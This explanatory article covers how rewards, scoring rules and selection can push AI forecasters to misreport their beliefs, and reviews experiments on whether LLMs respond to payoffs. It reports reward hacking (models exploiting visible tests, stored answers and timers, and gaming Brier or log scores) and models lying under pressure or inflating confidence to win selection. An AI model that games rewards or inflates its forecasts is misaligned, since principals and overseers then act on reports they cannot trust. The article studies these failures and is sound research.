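# How payment schemes affect the honesty of AI forecasts

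## What it means to pay a model for a forecast

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 100% that a forecaster gives as the chance that an event will happen. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make such forecasts about elections, oil prices and interest rates, and about their own work, such as whether they will complete a programming task. The people who build and use these models reward them for their forecasts in various ways, and some of those rewards favor a number that differs from the model's own estimate.

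Suppose a model estimates that an event has a 60% chance of happening, and its payment for a forecast has two parts. The first is an accuracy score, equal to 1 minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The second is a bonus of 0.10, which the model receives if a coordinating program selects its forecast for use. The program selects only forecasts of at least 80%. If the model reports 60%, its expected score is 0.76 and it gets no bonus. If it reports 80%, its expected score drops to 0.72, but the bonus raises the total to 0.82. The model's expected payment is therefore higher if it reports 80%, even though its estimate is still 60%.

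The example follows a general result from *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies groups of LLM agents that compete for a coordinator's attention. If overstating a probability by an amount *d* earns an agent a benefit *b*, the agent gains overall whenever *b* is greater than *d*² times the weight of the accuracy score. Here *d* is 0.2 and the weight is 1, so any bonus above 0.04 makes overstating worthwhile.

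The 60% is the model's belief, the probability it assigns to the event given the information it has. The 80% is its report. A misreport is a report that differs from the belief because the difference earns a higher payment, and inflation is a misreport that is higher than the belief. The principal is the person or software that requests the forecast and sets the payment. The principal sees only the report.

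### Ignorance, poor calibration and misreporting

Suppose the principal receives a forecast of 80% and the event does not happen. Nothing may have gone wrong, since events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. If something did go wrong, it could have been any of several different things.

A wrong forecast can still be honest, because the model may have lacked a fact. For example, a model that missed an article about a builder's bankruptcy might say there is an 80% chance that the builder's factory will open by June, and believe it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper on getting AI systems to tell what they know, makes the same point with the example of a referee who makes an honest but wrong call. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of lying in LLMs, measures accuracy by comparing the model's belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing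 the model's statement with its belief.

Poor calibration only shows over many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the events to which it gives 80% actually happen. If only 60% of them do, the forecaster is overconfident, though it may be sincere and simply overestimate the strength of its evidence. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated but useless, for example if it answers 50% every time when half of all events happen. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore describes the aim as forecasts that are as sharp (as definite) as possible while remaining calibrated.

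A model can misreport a well-calibrated belief, so Zhou and colleagues treat misreporting as separate from miscalibration in the model itself. The remedies also differ. Better research helps with missing facts. If events forecast at 80% happen only 60% of the time, the principal can correct for poor calibration by reading every 80% as 60%. The same correction works on misreports only while the model inflates its forecasts in a fixed pattern. If a model says 80% whenever its belief lies anywhere from 60% to 80%, nobody can tell from the report which of those probabilities it believed. The pattern is also likely to change if the payment does.

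To show that a model misreports, researchers need some way to establish what it believes. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) tell the model its true chance of succeeding at a task, so any gap between that figure and its report must come from the incentives. The MASK researchers ask the model twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that pressures it to deceive. Zhou and colleagues record the model's confidence first, then vary the payoff while holding its answer and evidence fixed. They also have the model report again with no payoff, because its number may change slightly the second time anyway.

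All of this assumes that an LLM has something we can call a belief. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tie belief to behavior. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a condition and, in a separate conversation, what it would do for that patient. If the stated probability is the belief that guides the model's choice, someone who knows that probability should learn nothing more about the diagnosis from the choice. If the choice does help predict the diagnosis beyond the stated probability, the model had information that it left out of its forecast. As the stated probability rises, the choices should also shift toward actions that make more sense if the patient has the condition.

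If a roughly rational agent fails either of these tests, its stated number cannot be the belief behind its choices. Passing them does not prove sincerity, since a model that answers and acts at random would pass the first. Across four medical settings, Yamin and colleagues found that the models' choices carried information missing from their stated probabilities, though the gap was small for the strongest models. It therefore seems reasonable to speak of beliefs in such models, but a stated number is an imperfect measure of the belief even when the model isn't rewarded for stating a different one.

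### Payment in training

Many current models go through reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For forecasting, developers can take questions whose outcomes are already known, hide the outcomes from the model, and compute the reward from its stated probability and what happened. *AlphaBet* (2026), a system of this kind, uses the squared error from the example above (the Brier score) with its sign reversed, and subtracts a penalty for badly formatted output. Formulas like this are popular because they give a forecaster no reason to misstate its belief, provided that the score is all it gets.

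A reward can change how a model answers even if the model is never told about it, sometimes in ways the developers did not foresee. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers trained a model to answer open questions about future events and state its confidence in each answer. With the Brier score as the only reward, the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near zero in about 40% of samples, because a correct guess made with low confidence added very little to its reward. When the researchers also rewarded correct answers, the share fell to about 4%.

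Developers usually cannot read a model's beliefs, so they reward it for true answers rather than for reporting what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains that this usually has the same effect, because a model's best chance of giving a true answer is to give the one it believes. Random mistakes by the people or programs that check the answers do not necessarily change this. Mistakes that the model can learn to predict are more dangerous, because an answer that matches the checker's mistake then gets a higher reward than a true one.

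That would be reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not want. Most known cases come from programming. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI testing, the evaluation organization METR reported models that exploited tests they could see, used stored answers or manipulated the timer that measured their speed. The survey also cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a related model that had gone through further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This suggests a link between reinforcement learning and hacking, but one model family on one benchmark is not enough to establish it.

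Reward hacking can also occur in prediction tasks, even when a model states no false probabilities. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) includes a toy task in which a model has to predict the next draw and say how confident it is. With a reward based on the Brier score, the model made a guess and gave it 25%. With a reward based on the log score (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened), it gave a useless answer, "-1", and a confidence of 0. That confidence was correct, since the answer had no chance of being right, and it earned a perfect log score of 0, whereas an honest guess at 25% has an expected score of about −0.56. The researchers did not see this behavior on a larger set of ordinary questions.

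### Payment in the instructions, and payment by selection

A principal can also describe a payment to a model after training. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for honesty under conflicting interests, does this with a short game. The model knows a true value and sends a message to a receiver, who then picks a number. The receiver does best by picking the true value. According to the prompt, the model's payoff is highest when the receiver's number is a fixed distance above the true value. If the true value is 0.6 and the distance is 0.2, the model does best when the receiver picks 0.8. One version of the prompt states only the payoffs. Another tells the model to maximize its own payoff, and a third gives the model's payoff formula but says that accurate and honest communication is important.

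The model receives no actual reward in such a game, and its weights don't change. The payment exists only as text, which the model may reason about, ignore or fail to understand. How the payment is presented seems to matter a good deal. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models almost always followed an incentive when the prompt listed the payoff of each option, but did so much less often when they had to work out the payoffs from the rules.

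Selection is the least visible kind of payment. Arghal and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who works with an AI coding agent. For each new feature, the agent states its confidence, and the engineer decides whether to delegate the job or do it herself. The agent earns its fee when she delegates, whether or not the code works, so only the prospect of losing her trust discourages it from overstating its confidence. In the systems that Zhou and colleagues study, a coordinator forwards the few contributions with the highest reported confidence, and the selected agents gain exposure or influence over the final decision.

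Selection can also act over months, without any calculation by the model. If a company tries out two versions of a forecaster and keeps the one customers come back to, and customers like confident answers, the version that inflates its confidence will survive, even though nobody trained it or told it to do so. Arghal and colleagues similarly write that an aim such as revenue or engagement "need not be malicious or explicitly designed". They mention training on human feedback, a dominant practice in the industry, which other researchers have found to induce flattery and manipulation. In that training, users' approval becomes a reward for the model instead of only deciding which model a company keeps.

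### What "self-interested" means here

Researchers who study these problems borrow much of their language from economics and often call the forecaster strategic or self-interested. They mean that the model's reports tend to move toward whichever report would earn the highest payoff, which can happen even if the model doesn't want money or anything else. Training can make this tendency a habit, an instruction to maximize a payoff can produce it for the length of a conversation, and selection can produce it by removing the models that lack it.

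Money earned from a model's forecasts usually goes to someone other than the model. The startup FutureSearch bets on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI's forecasts differ from the market's. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that these bets gained 6% on an initial $100,000 between June and September 2026. The company keeps the profit, and the model's "gain", if it has one, is that the company continues to use it.

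How closely a model acts as if it wants a payment has to be tested for each model and each payment. Experimenters who pay people can assume that people prefer more money to less. Yamin and colleagues think any such assumption about an LLM is hard to justify, and they designed their tests of belief to work whatever the model's preferences are.

### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

On standard questions, which ask whether a well-defined event will happen within weeks or months, the best AI systems are now about level with the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts in that comparison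 dated from 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, but its objection is fair. However, newer results from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which uses current human forecasts, also suggest rough parity. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant, whereas the gap in the second quarter of 2025 was about 20 points. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans and machines. It is still unsettled whether AI matches the best humans on harder kinds of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that experts still think AI is worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a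 market crash.

People already act on AI forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported that hedge funds are among the quickest buyers, and that the startup Mantic has worked for a large American company and the British government. When AI forecasts were poor, a careful client would have discounted all of them, including the inflated ones. But a client who has good reason to think that the system forecasts better than its own staff will tend to accept the number, and will find it hard to notice that a 60% forecast has been inflated to 80%. Good benchmark results give limited protection, because a system that scores well for accuracy on ForecastBench may report differently to a client who rewards confidence.

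## Proper scoring rules and the conditions they depend on

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a reported probability and the outcome into a payment. The rule is proper if a forecaster can never raise its expected payment by reporting something other than its belief, and strictly proper if every other report lowers it. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to weather forecasting. In 1950 Glenn Brier wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and proposed the squared error, the Brier score from section 1. In 1956 John McCarthy stated the general definition.

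The definition of a proper scoring rule concerns expected payment, calculated from the forecaster's own belief before the outcome is known. Once the outcome is known, some other forecast would nearly always have scored better. If a forecaster says 70% and the event doesn't happen, 10% would have scored higher, but the forecaster had no reason to say 10% at the time.

### Why truth is the best report under the Brier score

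Suppose a model believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. Its Brier score will be (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not, and lower is better. Since the model gives the event a probability of *q*, its expected loss is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Both sides expand to *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*. The term *q*(1 − *q*) depends only on the belief, so the model cannot change it by changing its report. The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero if the model reports its belief and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the only best one.

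If the model assigns an event a 70% probability, for example, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting 80% raises this to 0.22, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. The 0.21 comes from the model's uncertainty about the event, so no report can remove it.

A simpler, linear rule pays the forecaster the probability it gave to whatever happened, but this rewards exaggeration. A report of 70% earns 0.70 if the event happens and 0.30 if it does not. If the forecaster believes the probability is 70%, its expected payment for a report *p* is 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), or 0.3 + 0.4*p*. This rises with *p*, so the best report is 100%, which earns 0.70 on average, compared with 0.58 for the honest report. A forecaster with any belief above 50% does best to report 100%, and one with any belief below 50% does best to report 0%, so the principal learns only which outcome the forecaster thinks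 is more likely.

### The log and spherical scores

The log score, which section 1 introduced, gives a score of ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. I. J. Good proposed it in 1952. The expected score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which has a single peak at *p* = *q*. The score has no lower limit, so a forecaster that reports 100% for an event that does not happen scores minus infinity. Developers also use the log score to train language models to predict the next word of a text, so these models are trained with a proper scoring rule long before anyone asks them for a forecast.

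The spherical score, which comes from psychology, corrects the linear rule by dividing the probability given to what happened by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). If the report is drawn as an arrow on a flat sheet, with *p* as its horizontal part and 1 − *p* as its vertical part, the division gives every arrow the same length. Only the direction then matters, and the expected score is highest when the report's arrow points the same way as the belief's.

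The table gives the expected payment for five reports when the belief is 70%. Higher is better in every column.

| Report | Linear rule | 1 − Brier score | Log score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.69 | 0.707 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.79 | −0.61 | 0.762 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.64 | 0.752 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.76 | 0.729 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | −∞ | 0.700 |

Under all three proper rules, a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes, but the rules penalize other reports differently. Suppose one forecaster believes 70% and reports 80%, while another believes 95% and reports 99%. Under the Brier score, the second forecaster's expected penalty is 0.0016, about a sixth of the first's. Under the log score, the second's is 0.041, which is larger than the first's 0.028. The log score is therefore the better choice for a principal who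 worries most about false certainty. The choice of rule also matters when comparing honest forecasters, because, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

### The general form, and the cost of a misreport

Every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function, meaning a curve that bends upward like the side view of a bowl. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral thesis on scoring rules, sets out this result, which goes back to McCarthy and to the statistician Leonard Savage. Take a convex curve *F* over the probabilities from 0 to 1. When the forecaster reports *p*, draw the straight line that touches the curve at *p*. The forecaster's payment is the height of that line at 1 if the event happens, and its height at 0 if it does not. As a formula, the payment is

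*F*(*p*) + *F*′(*p*)(*y* − *p*),

where *F*′(*p*) is the slope of the curve at *p*, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not.

If the forecaster believes *q*, its expected payment is the height of this line at *q*. A convex curve is never below a line that touches it, so the expected payment can't exceed the height of the curve at *q*. The forecaster reaches that height by reporting *q*, which selects the line that touches the curve there. An honest forecaster therefore expects to earn the height of the curve, which is why *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) calls *F* the expected reward function. The paper also gives the formula for recovering the whole rule from *F*. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves the correspondence in both directions for yes-or-no events.

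With the payment 1 minus the Brier score, the curve is *F*(*p*) = 1 − *p* + *p*². At a report of 80%, its height is 0.84 and its slope is 0.6. The tangent line there reaches 0.96 at *p* = 1, which is the payment if the event happens, and 0.36 at *p* = 0, which is the payment if it doesn't. At *p* = 0.7, the line has a height of 0.78 and the curve has a height of 0.79, so a forecaster that believes 70% expects to be paid 0.01 less if it reports 80%.

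Mathematicians call this gap the Bregman divergence. In general it is

*F*(*q*) − *F*(*p*) − *F*′(*p*)(*q* − *p*),

and it gives the expected cost of reporting *p* while believing *q* under any proper rule. For the Brier score it comes to (*p* − *q*)². For the log score it comes to *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)), a quantity known in information theory as relative entropy.

Small lies carry very little expected penalty. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for a misreport of size *d* is only *d*², so it is 0.01 for a misreport of 10 percentage points and 0.0001 for one of 1 point. Other smooth rules share the problem, because a smooth curve stays close to its tangent line near the point where they touch.

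A designer with a limited budget can't fix this by bending the curve more sharply everywhere. The curve's slope at *p* is the forecaster's payment if the event happens minus its payment if the event doesn't. If all payments must lie between 0 and 1, the slope must stay between −1 and 1. The Brier score already uses that whole range and bends the curve evenly. A rule with the same limits that increases the expected loss from misreporting around one probability has to reduce it around another.

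In the extreme case, the designer puts the whole bend at one point, which makes the curve a V. With the point at 50%, the forecaster gets 1 for being on the right side of 50% and 0 for being on the wrong side. A model whose belief is 40% loses 0.2 on average by reporting 60%, five times its loss under the Brier score. But a model whose belief is 51% loses nothing by reporting 99%, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Still, Wu shows that when payments are bounded and the principal wants a single number, a V with its point at the forecaster's starting estimate gives the strongest incentive to do research. The quadratic rule, of which the Brier score is one form, does worse by only a constant factor.

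### The conditions

The proof above compares expected scores and nothing else. It holds only if nothing outside the score makes one report more attractive than another, and if the forecaster really does go for the highest expected score. In detail, this means:

1. The score is everything the forecaster gains from its report. In the example that opened section 1, a bonus of 0.10 outweighed a Brier cost of 0.04. A gain that does not depend on the report does no harm, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that a designer can add any amount that depends only on the outcome. But because small misreports cost so little, even a slight gain from a higher number can make some inflation worthwhile.
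2. The forecaster receives its own score, and not a prize for beating other forecasters.
3. The forecast does not change the event. The proof varies the report *p* while holding the probability *q* fixed.
4. Somebody observes the outcome and uses it to score the report.
5. The forecaster maximizes its expected payment. It has to care about the average and not about the spread of possible payments, and it has to find the report that gives the highest average.
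6. If the payment is a training reward, the training algorithm optimizes the rule as written. When developers cut off extreme scores, or rescale them in a way that depends on the model's own answers, the model may be learning from a rule that is no longer proper.

Economists use scoring rules to find out what people believe. The rules require forecasters to maximize their expected payment, and people often fail to do so, which is why economists have worked longest on this requirement.

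### Risk aversion

A risk-averse forecaster will accept a lower expected payment to make the payment depend less on luck. Under the Brier score it can do this by moving its report toward 50%. Suppose the payment is 1 minus the Brier score, in dollars, and the forecaster believes 80%. An honest report earns 96 cents if the event happens and 36 cents if not. A report of 70% earns 91 cents if the event happens and 51 cents if not, which lowers the expected payment by 1 cent. If the forecaster's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, so that each extra cent matters less than the one before, its best report is about 74%.

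Chambers, Healy and Lambert, in *Dual Scoring*, work out the best report for a very broad class of forecasters. Their formula is simplest when the forecaster's risk aversion does not depend on how much money it already has. The best report is then the *p* that minimizes

*V*(*p*) + *R*(*p*, *q*)/α.

*V*(*p*) is the expected payment of an honest forecaster whose belief is *p*, the curve *F* from above. *R*(*p*, *q*) is the relative entropy between the report and the belief, which grows as they move apart. The number α measures risk aversion. Under the Brier score, *V* is lowest at 50%, where the payment is the same whatever happens, so the formula describes a compromise between a certain payment and an honest report. With a belief of 80% and payments between 0 and 1, the formula gives a report of about 72% when α is 1 and about 56% when α is 10. As α approaches 0, the report approaches the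 belief.

The same theory covers forecasters that have no single belief. Suppose a forecaster believes only that the chance is between 60% and 80%, and judges each report by the lowest average payment it could bring within that range. It will report the probability in the range with the lowest *V*. Under the Brier score, this is 60%, the probability in the range closest to 50%.

Chambers and colleagues also show that a designer who knows an upper limit on the forecaster's risk aversion can start from any proper rule and construct one that keeps misreports within a chosen margin. In the case above, smaller payments are enough. Cutting every payment to a tenth has the same effect as cutting α to a tenth, so the forecaster that reported 72% would now report about 79%. But the forecaster would also lose only a tenth as much by misreporting deliberately, which makes smaller payments a bad choice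 if it has something else to gain from a higher number.

### Paying in chances instead of money

The binarized scoring rule, which Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published in 2013, instead pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. The forecaster above would get a 96% chance of the prize instead of 96 cents, and a 36% chance instead of 36 cents. The only possible results are winning and not winning, so there is no safer middle amount to prefer. Anyone who wants the prize should want the highest overall chance of winning it, however much they dislike risk. If the forecaster's belief is 80%, an honest report gives an overall chance of 84%, while a report of 70% gives 83% and a report of 60% gives 80%.

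The principal can run this scheme without showing anyone a formula. A computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the event happens, the forecaster wins when its report is above the smaller number. If the event does not happen, the forecaster wins when its report is below the larger number.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh. They told each participant the chance that a randomly chosen urn was red (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) and asked them to report it, with an $8 prize at stake. Since the right answer was on the screen, the researchers could count any other answer as a false report. They told all participants that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. They also showed one group exactly how each possible report would affect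 their chances.

In the group that saw the figures, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% in the group that did not. When the true chance was not 50%, the gap was wider, at 52.8% against 20.3%, and the informed participants' false reports tended to err toward 50%. One informed participant explained afterwards that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of winning the money, whichever urn it was.

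A third group started without the figures but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned. The share of their reports that were false rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. The researchers also offered 162 people the same pairs of chances as plain lotteries, with no forecasting task, and most failed to choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning.

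Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain this. The lottery design should have removed its effect, and participants' choices in separate gambles did not predict who would report falsely. Some people had trouble combining the two chances into one. When the researchers supplied a calculator that did it for them, false reports fell to 32.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and no longer tended toward 50%. By Danz and colleagues' rough estimate, when the true chance was not 50%, 38% of the false reports came from the task itself (for example, confusion about it), 25% from the difficulty of combining chances, and 37% from something else about the incentives. That last share may reflect a wish to hedge. The flatness of the rule probably made hedging easier, since a report 10 points off lowered the chance of winning by only one percentage point, worth 8 cents.

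Showing people the payment figures also raised false reports, from 25.6% to 39.2%, under a quadratic rule that paid in money instead of by lottery. False reports can change what a principal concludes. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of gender and competition, in which men were more confident of winning a tournament than women who performed equally well. They found a gap of 15 percentage points when participants did not see the payment figures, but only 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when they did.

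Proper rules are still useful for people. Earlier experiments, which Danz and colleagues cite, found that such rules draw out better reports than improper ones, and that even improper ones beat no payment at all. But the evidence above suggests that many participants tell the truth because someone has assured them that it pays, and that some stop once they look at the payoff numbers. Hiding the numbers works, but the researchers are uneasy about recommending it because the incentives are supposed to be what makes people honest. They prefer simpler questions with sharper incentives. For example, an experimenter who only needs to know whether a person's belief is above 30% could ask just that and make the wrong answer costly, which amounts to putting the bend of the curve at 30%.

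A language model can do the arithmetic more easily than a student, and may not hedge. Still, a developer who plans to explain a scoring formula in a prompt could first run the same comparison, with and without the formula, on questions whose correct probabilities are known.

### Does a floor on losses keep a rule truthful?

Forecasters also dislike the rare, very large losses that some rules allow, but limiting those losses by setting a minimum score generally means that honest reports no longer have the best expected score. Suppose the log score has a floor of −2 and a model believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. An honest report has an expected score of −0.61, the same as without the floor, because neither outcome would score below −2. A report of 100%, which would risk a score of minus infinity without the floor, now scores 0 if the event happens and −2 if it doesn't. Its expected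 score is −0.60, the highest of any report.

A scoring rule can limit losses and still be strictly proper. The Brier score, for example, is strictly proper and never exceeds 1. Adding a floor to an existing rule's scores causes trouble because it removes the penalty from the reports that only the penalty made unattractive. A principal who wants to keep the log score can restrict the reports instead. If the forecaster may only report probabilities between 1% and 99%, its score never falls below about −4.6, and its best report is still its belief when that belief lies within the range.

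A floor does less damage if forecasters rarely reach it. *LLM eBay* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relies on this in its design for a marketplace where people sell language models they have adapted to a particular writing style. The seller describes the style as a list of numbers. The platform runs the model on hidden prompts, measures the style of the output, and uses a quadratic rule to score the description against that measurement. As with a probability forecast, a false description lowers the expected score by the squared distance between it and the truth, provided the measurement is right on average. For each sale, the seller receives the posted price plus 0.6 times the price times the score, with the score floored at −0.2. The score can therefore reduce the seller's payment by at most 12% of the price, even if the measurement is badly wrong.

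Shen and colleagues prove a limit on the harm the floor can do. The honest description's expected advantage over a false one is at least the squared distance between them, minus the average amount that the floor adds to each of the two scores. They calculate that an honest seller would reach the floor fewer than 3 times in 100,000, so the floor barely changes the honest score, but it also raises the scores of sellers who lie. If all descriptions have the same standard length, an honest one scores 1 on average and a false one at squared distance *D* scores 1 − *D*. Beyond a squared distance of 1.2, the floor keeps every false description's score near −0.2. Honesty still earns the highest score by a wide margin, and small lies lower the score about as much as they would without the floor, but a seller who is already lying heavily does not lower their score further by lying more.

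Honesty may not also earn the highest profit, because a description that matches what buyers want brings in more sales. Shen and colleagues show that telling the truth is the seller's best choice only if the profit from those extra sales is no larger than the score payments the seller would lose by lying. This is the first condition in the list above.

In the paper's simulations, 67.7% of sellers avoided losses without the floor, and all of them did with it. The average error in the descriptions was 0.015 in both cases, which the paper takes as a sign that the floor does not reduce honesty. But the floor could not have affected the error in these simulations, because the sellers did not choose the most profitable lies. They exaggerated according to a fixed formula that depends on the weight of the score in the payment and not on the floor.

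The participation figures are also hard to reconcile with the calculation. If honest sellers almost never reach the floor, removing it should hardly affect them. Yet without it, 32.3% of sellers lost money, and the paper describes them as honest but unlucky. The simulated scores must have varied far more than the calculation assumes. With that much variation, sellers would reach the floor often, and the argument that the floor is harmless because sellers rarely reach it would not hold.

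## Whether language models respond to payment

The theory of scoring rules assumes that a forecaster has a belief and reports whichever number earns the highest expected payment. Researchers have tested both parts of this assumption on language models. It makes little sense to say that a model misreports if it has no stable belief, and the choice of scoring rule hardly matters if the model has beliefs but payment doesn't affect what it reports. Most of the experiments in this section describe the payment in a prompt, so they don't test the effect of using payment in training.

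### Ways to infer a belief

The simplest way to learn what a model believes is to ask it when it has no incentive to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* does this with 1,500 examples, each about a matter of fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers ask the model a neutral question three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They treat the model as having a belief only if its answers agree. They then pressure it to deceive, for example by asking for a press statement that the truth would undermine. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the belief, but not if it is evasive.

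Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Among ten well-known models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 27% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63%. To check their labels, the researchers took GPT-4o out of its assigned role after each answer and asked whether the answer had been true. Its replies agreed with the labels in 84% of cases.

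A comparison with neutral questions cannot detect a distortion that is always present. If training has taught a model to sound sure of itself, for example, it will also sound sure in the neutral condition. Models' probability estimates are also noisier than their factual answers. When Yamin and colleagues asked models for the same medical probability five times, the answers had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points on average, so a single answer would not reveal a misreport of 5 points.

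Yamin and colleagues' method, described in section 1, compares what a model says with what it does. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases from each of four diagnostic tasks. The model could diagnose a condition such as structural heart disease, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's choices revealed information that its stated probabilities did not. To measure this gap, the researchers trained a separate statistical model to predict the diagnosis from the stated probability, then added the choice as a second input. Adding the choice reduced the prediction error by about 5% on average for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama. The models did better on the other test, which checks whether choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Nine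 combinations clearly passed and only one, Llama on childhood fever, clearly failed.

Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a deceptive model could defeat this method by making its choices fit its false probabilities. They also found that the stated probabilities are often inconsistent with one another. For example, the probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities for smokers and non-smokers, weighted by how likely the patient is to be each. The models' probabilities typically differed from this average by much more than those of a simple statistical model did. What looks like a model's belief may therefore depend partly on how the question divides up the problem.

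The third method is to tell the model the true probability, as Danz and colleagues did with their urns and Arghal and colleagues did with their coding agents. However, the model may not use that number as given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, showed small open models one of their own earlier answers, told them the chance that it was correct, and asked whether to submit it. The OLMo 3 models relied almost entirely on the stated chance. The Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 models gave about as much weight to their own estimate, so the probability they acted on differed somewhat from the one in the prompt.

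### Same wording, different payoff

Researchers disagree about how language models respond to payment. Some think models are strategic reporters that work out which answers pay most and shift toward them. Others think models follow the tone of the instruction, and that a payoff matters mainly as a hint about the kind of answer the user wants. Varying the payoff and the wording separately should distinguish the two, because a strategic reporter would respond to the payoff and a follower of tone to the wording.

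In a small test, Yamin and colleagues told each model that they would use the Brier score and asked for its best estimate. For both versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1, the reports differed from those under the ordinary prompt by 7 to 11 percentage points, about as much as repeated answers to the ordinary prompt vary. Llama's reports differed by 22 points, more than twice its usual variation.

The first three models did not shift their reports, as the theory predicts for honest forecasters, since a proper rule gives them no reason to change. But a model that ignores scoring rules would not shift either. Llama's shift is harder to explain. Either its ordinary reports did not match its beliefs, or the extra sentences changed its answers for reasons unrelated to the payoff. An improper rule would better test whether models respond to payment. Under the linear rule of section 2, for example,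 a model that maximizes its expected payment should move its report to 0% or 100%.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the payoff much more. Their models could answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points. The prompt stated λ, which ranged from 0.1 to 100. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 9% at the lowest penalty and 99% at the highest.

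The models kept answering almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was about 51% when the penalty for a mistake was 10 points or more. Given those confidence levels, it should have skipped nearly every question, but its choices matched the best policy only 19% of the time. Having a simple program apply the formula to the model's stated confidence would have raised its average score, scaled by the penalty, from −0.69 to almost 0. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference for any of them.

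This is strong evidence against the strategic reading. Wang and colleagues point out that the models may have been surer than they said, but to justify answering at the highest penalty, they would have needed to be 99% sure on questions they usually got wrong. Their stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose, which was the right response because the score depended only on their answers.

Moon found something similar in 12 versions of four small open models. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0, and abstaining *t*, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain much more often, but their abstention rate fell by 5.5 percentage points. Telling the models their chance of being right didn't help much. On a scale from 0 for ignoring *t* to 1 for following it exactly, they scored 0.04 on average.

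Larger models are somewhat more responsive. Moon's probe gave 0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.31 for Phi-4, although their decisions about real questions still barely changed with *t*. Moon also cites a case study in which four frontier models abstained more as *t* rose, though at *t* = 0.75 and 0.9 they would all have scored higher by never answering. According to Moon's summary, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) likewise found that large models abstained more when told to be more certain before answering. But these models seem to react in the right direction without doing the calculation. GPT-4o, for example, abstained on 47% of questions even when told to answer if it was at least 10% sure.

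### Same payoff, different wording

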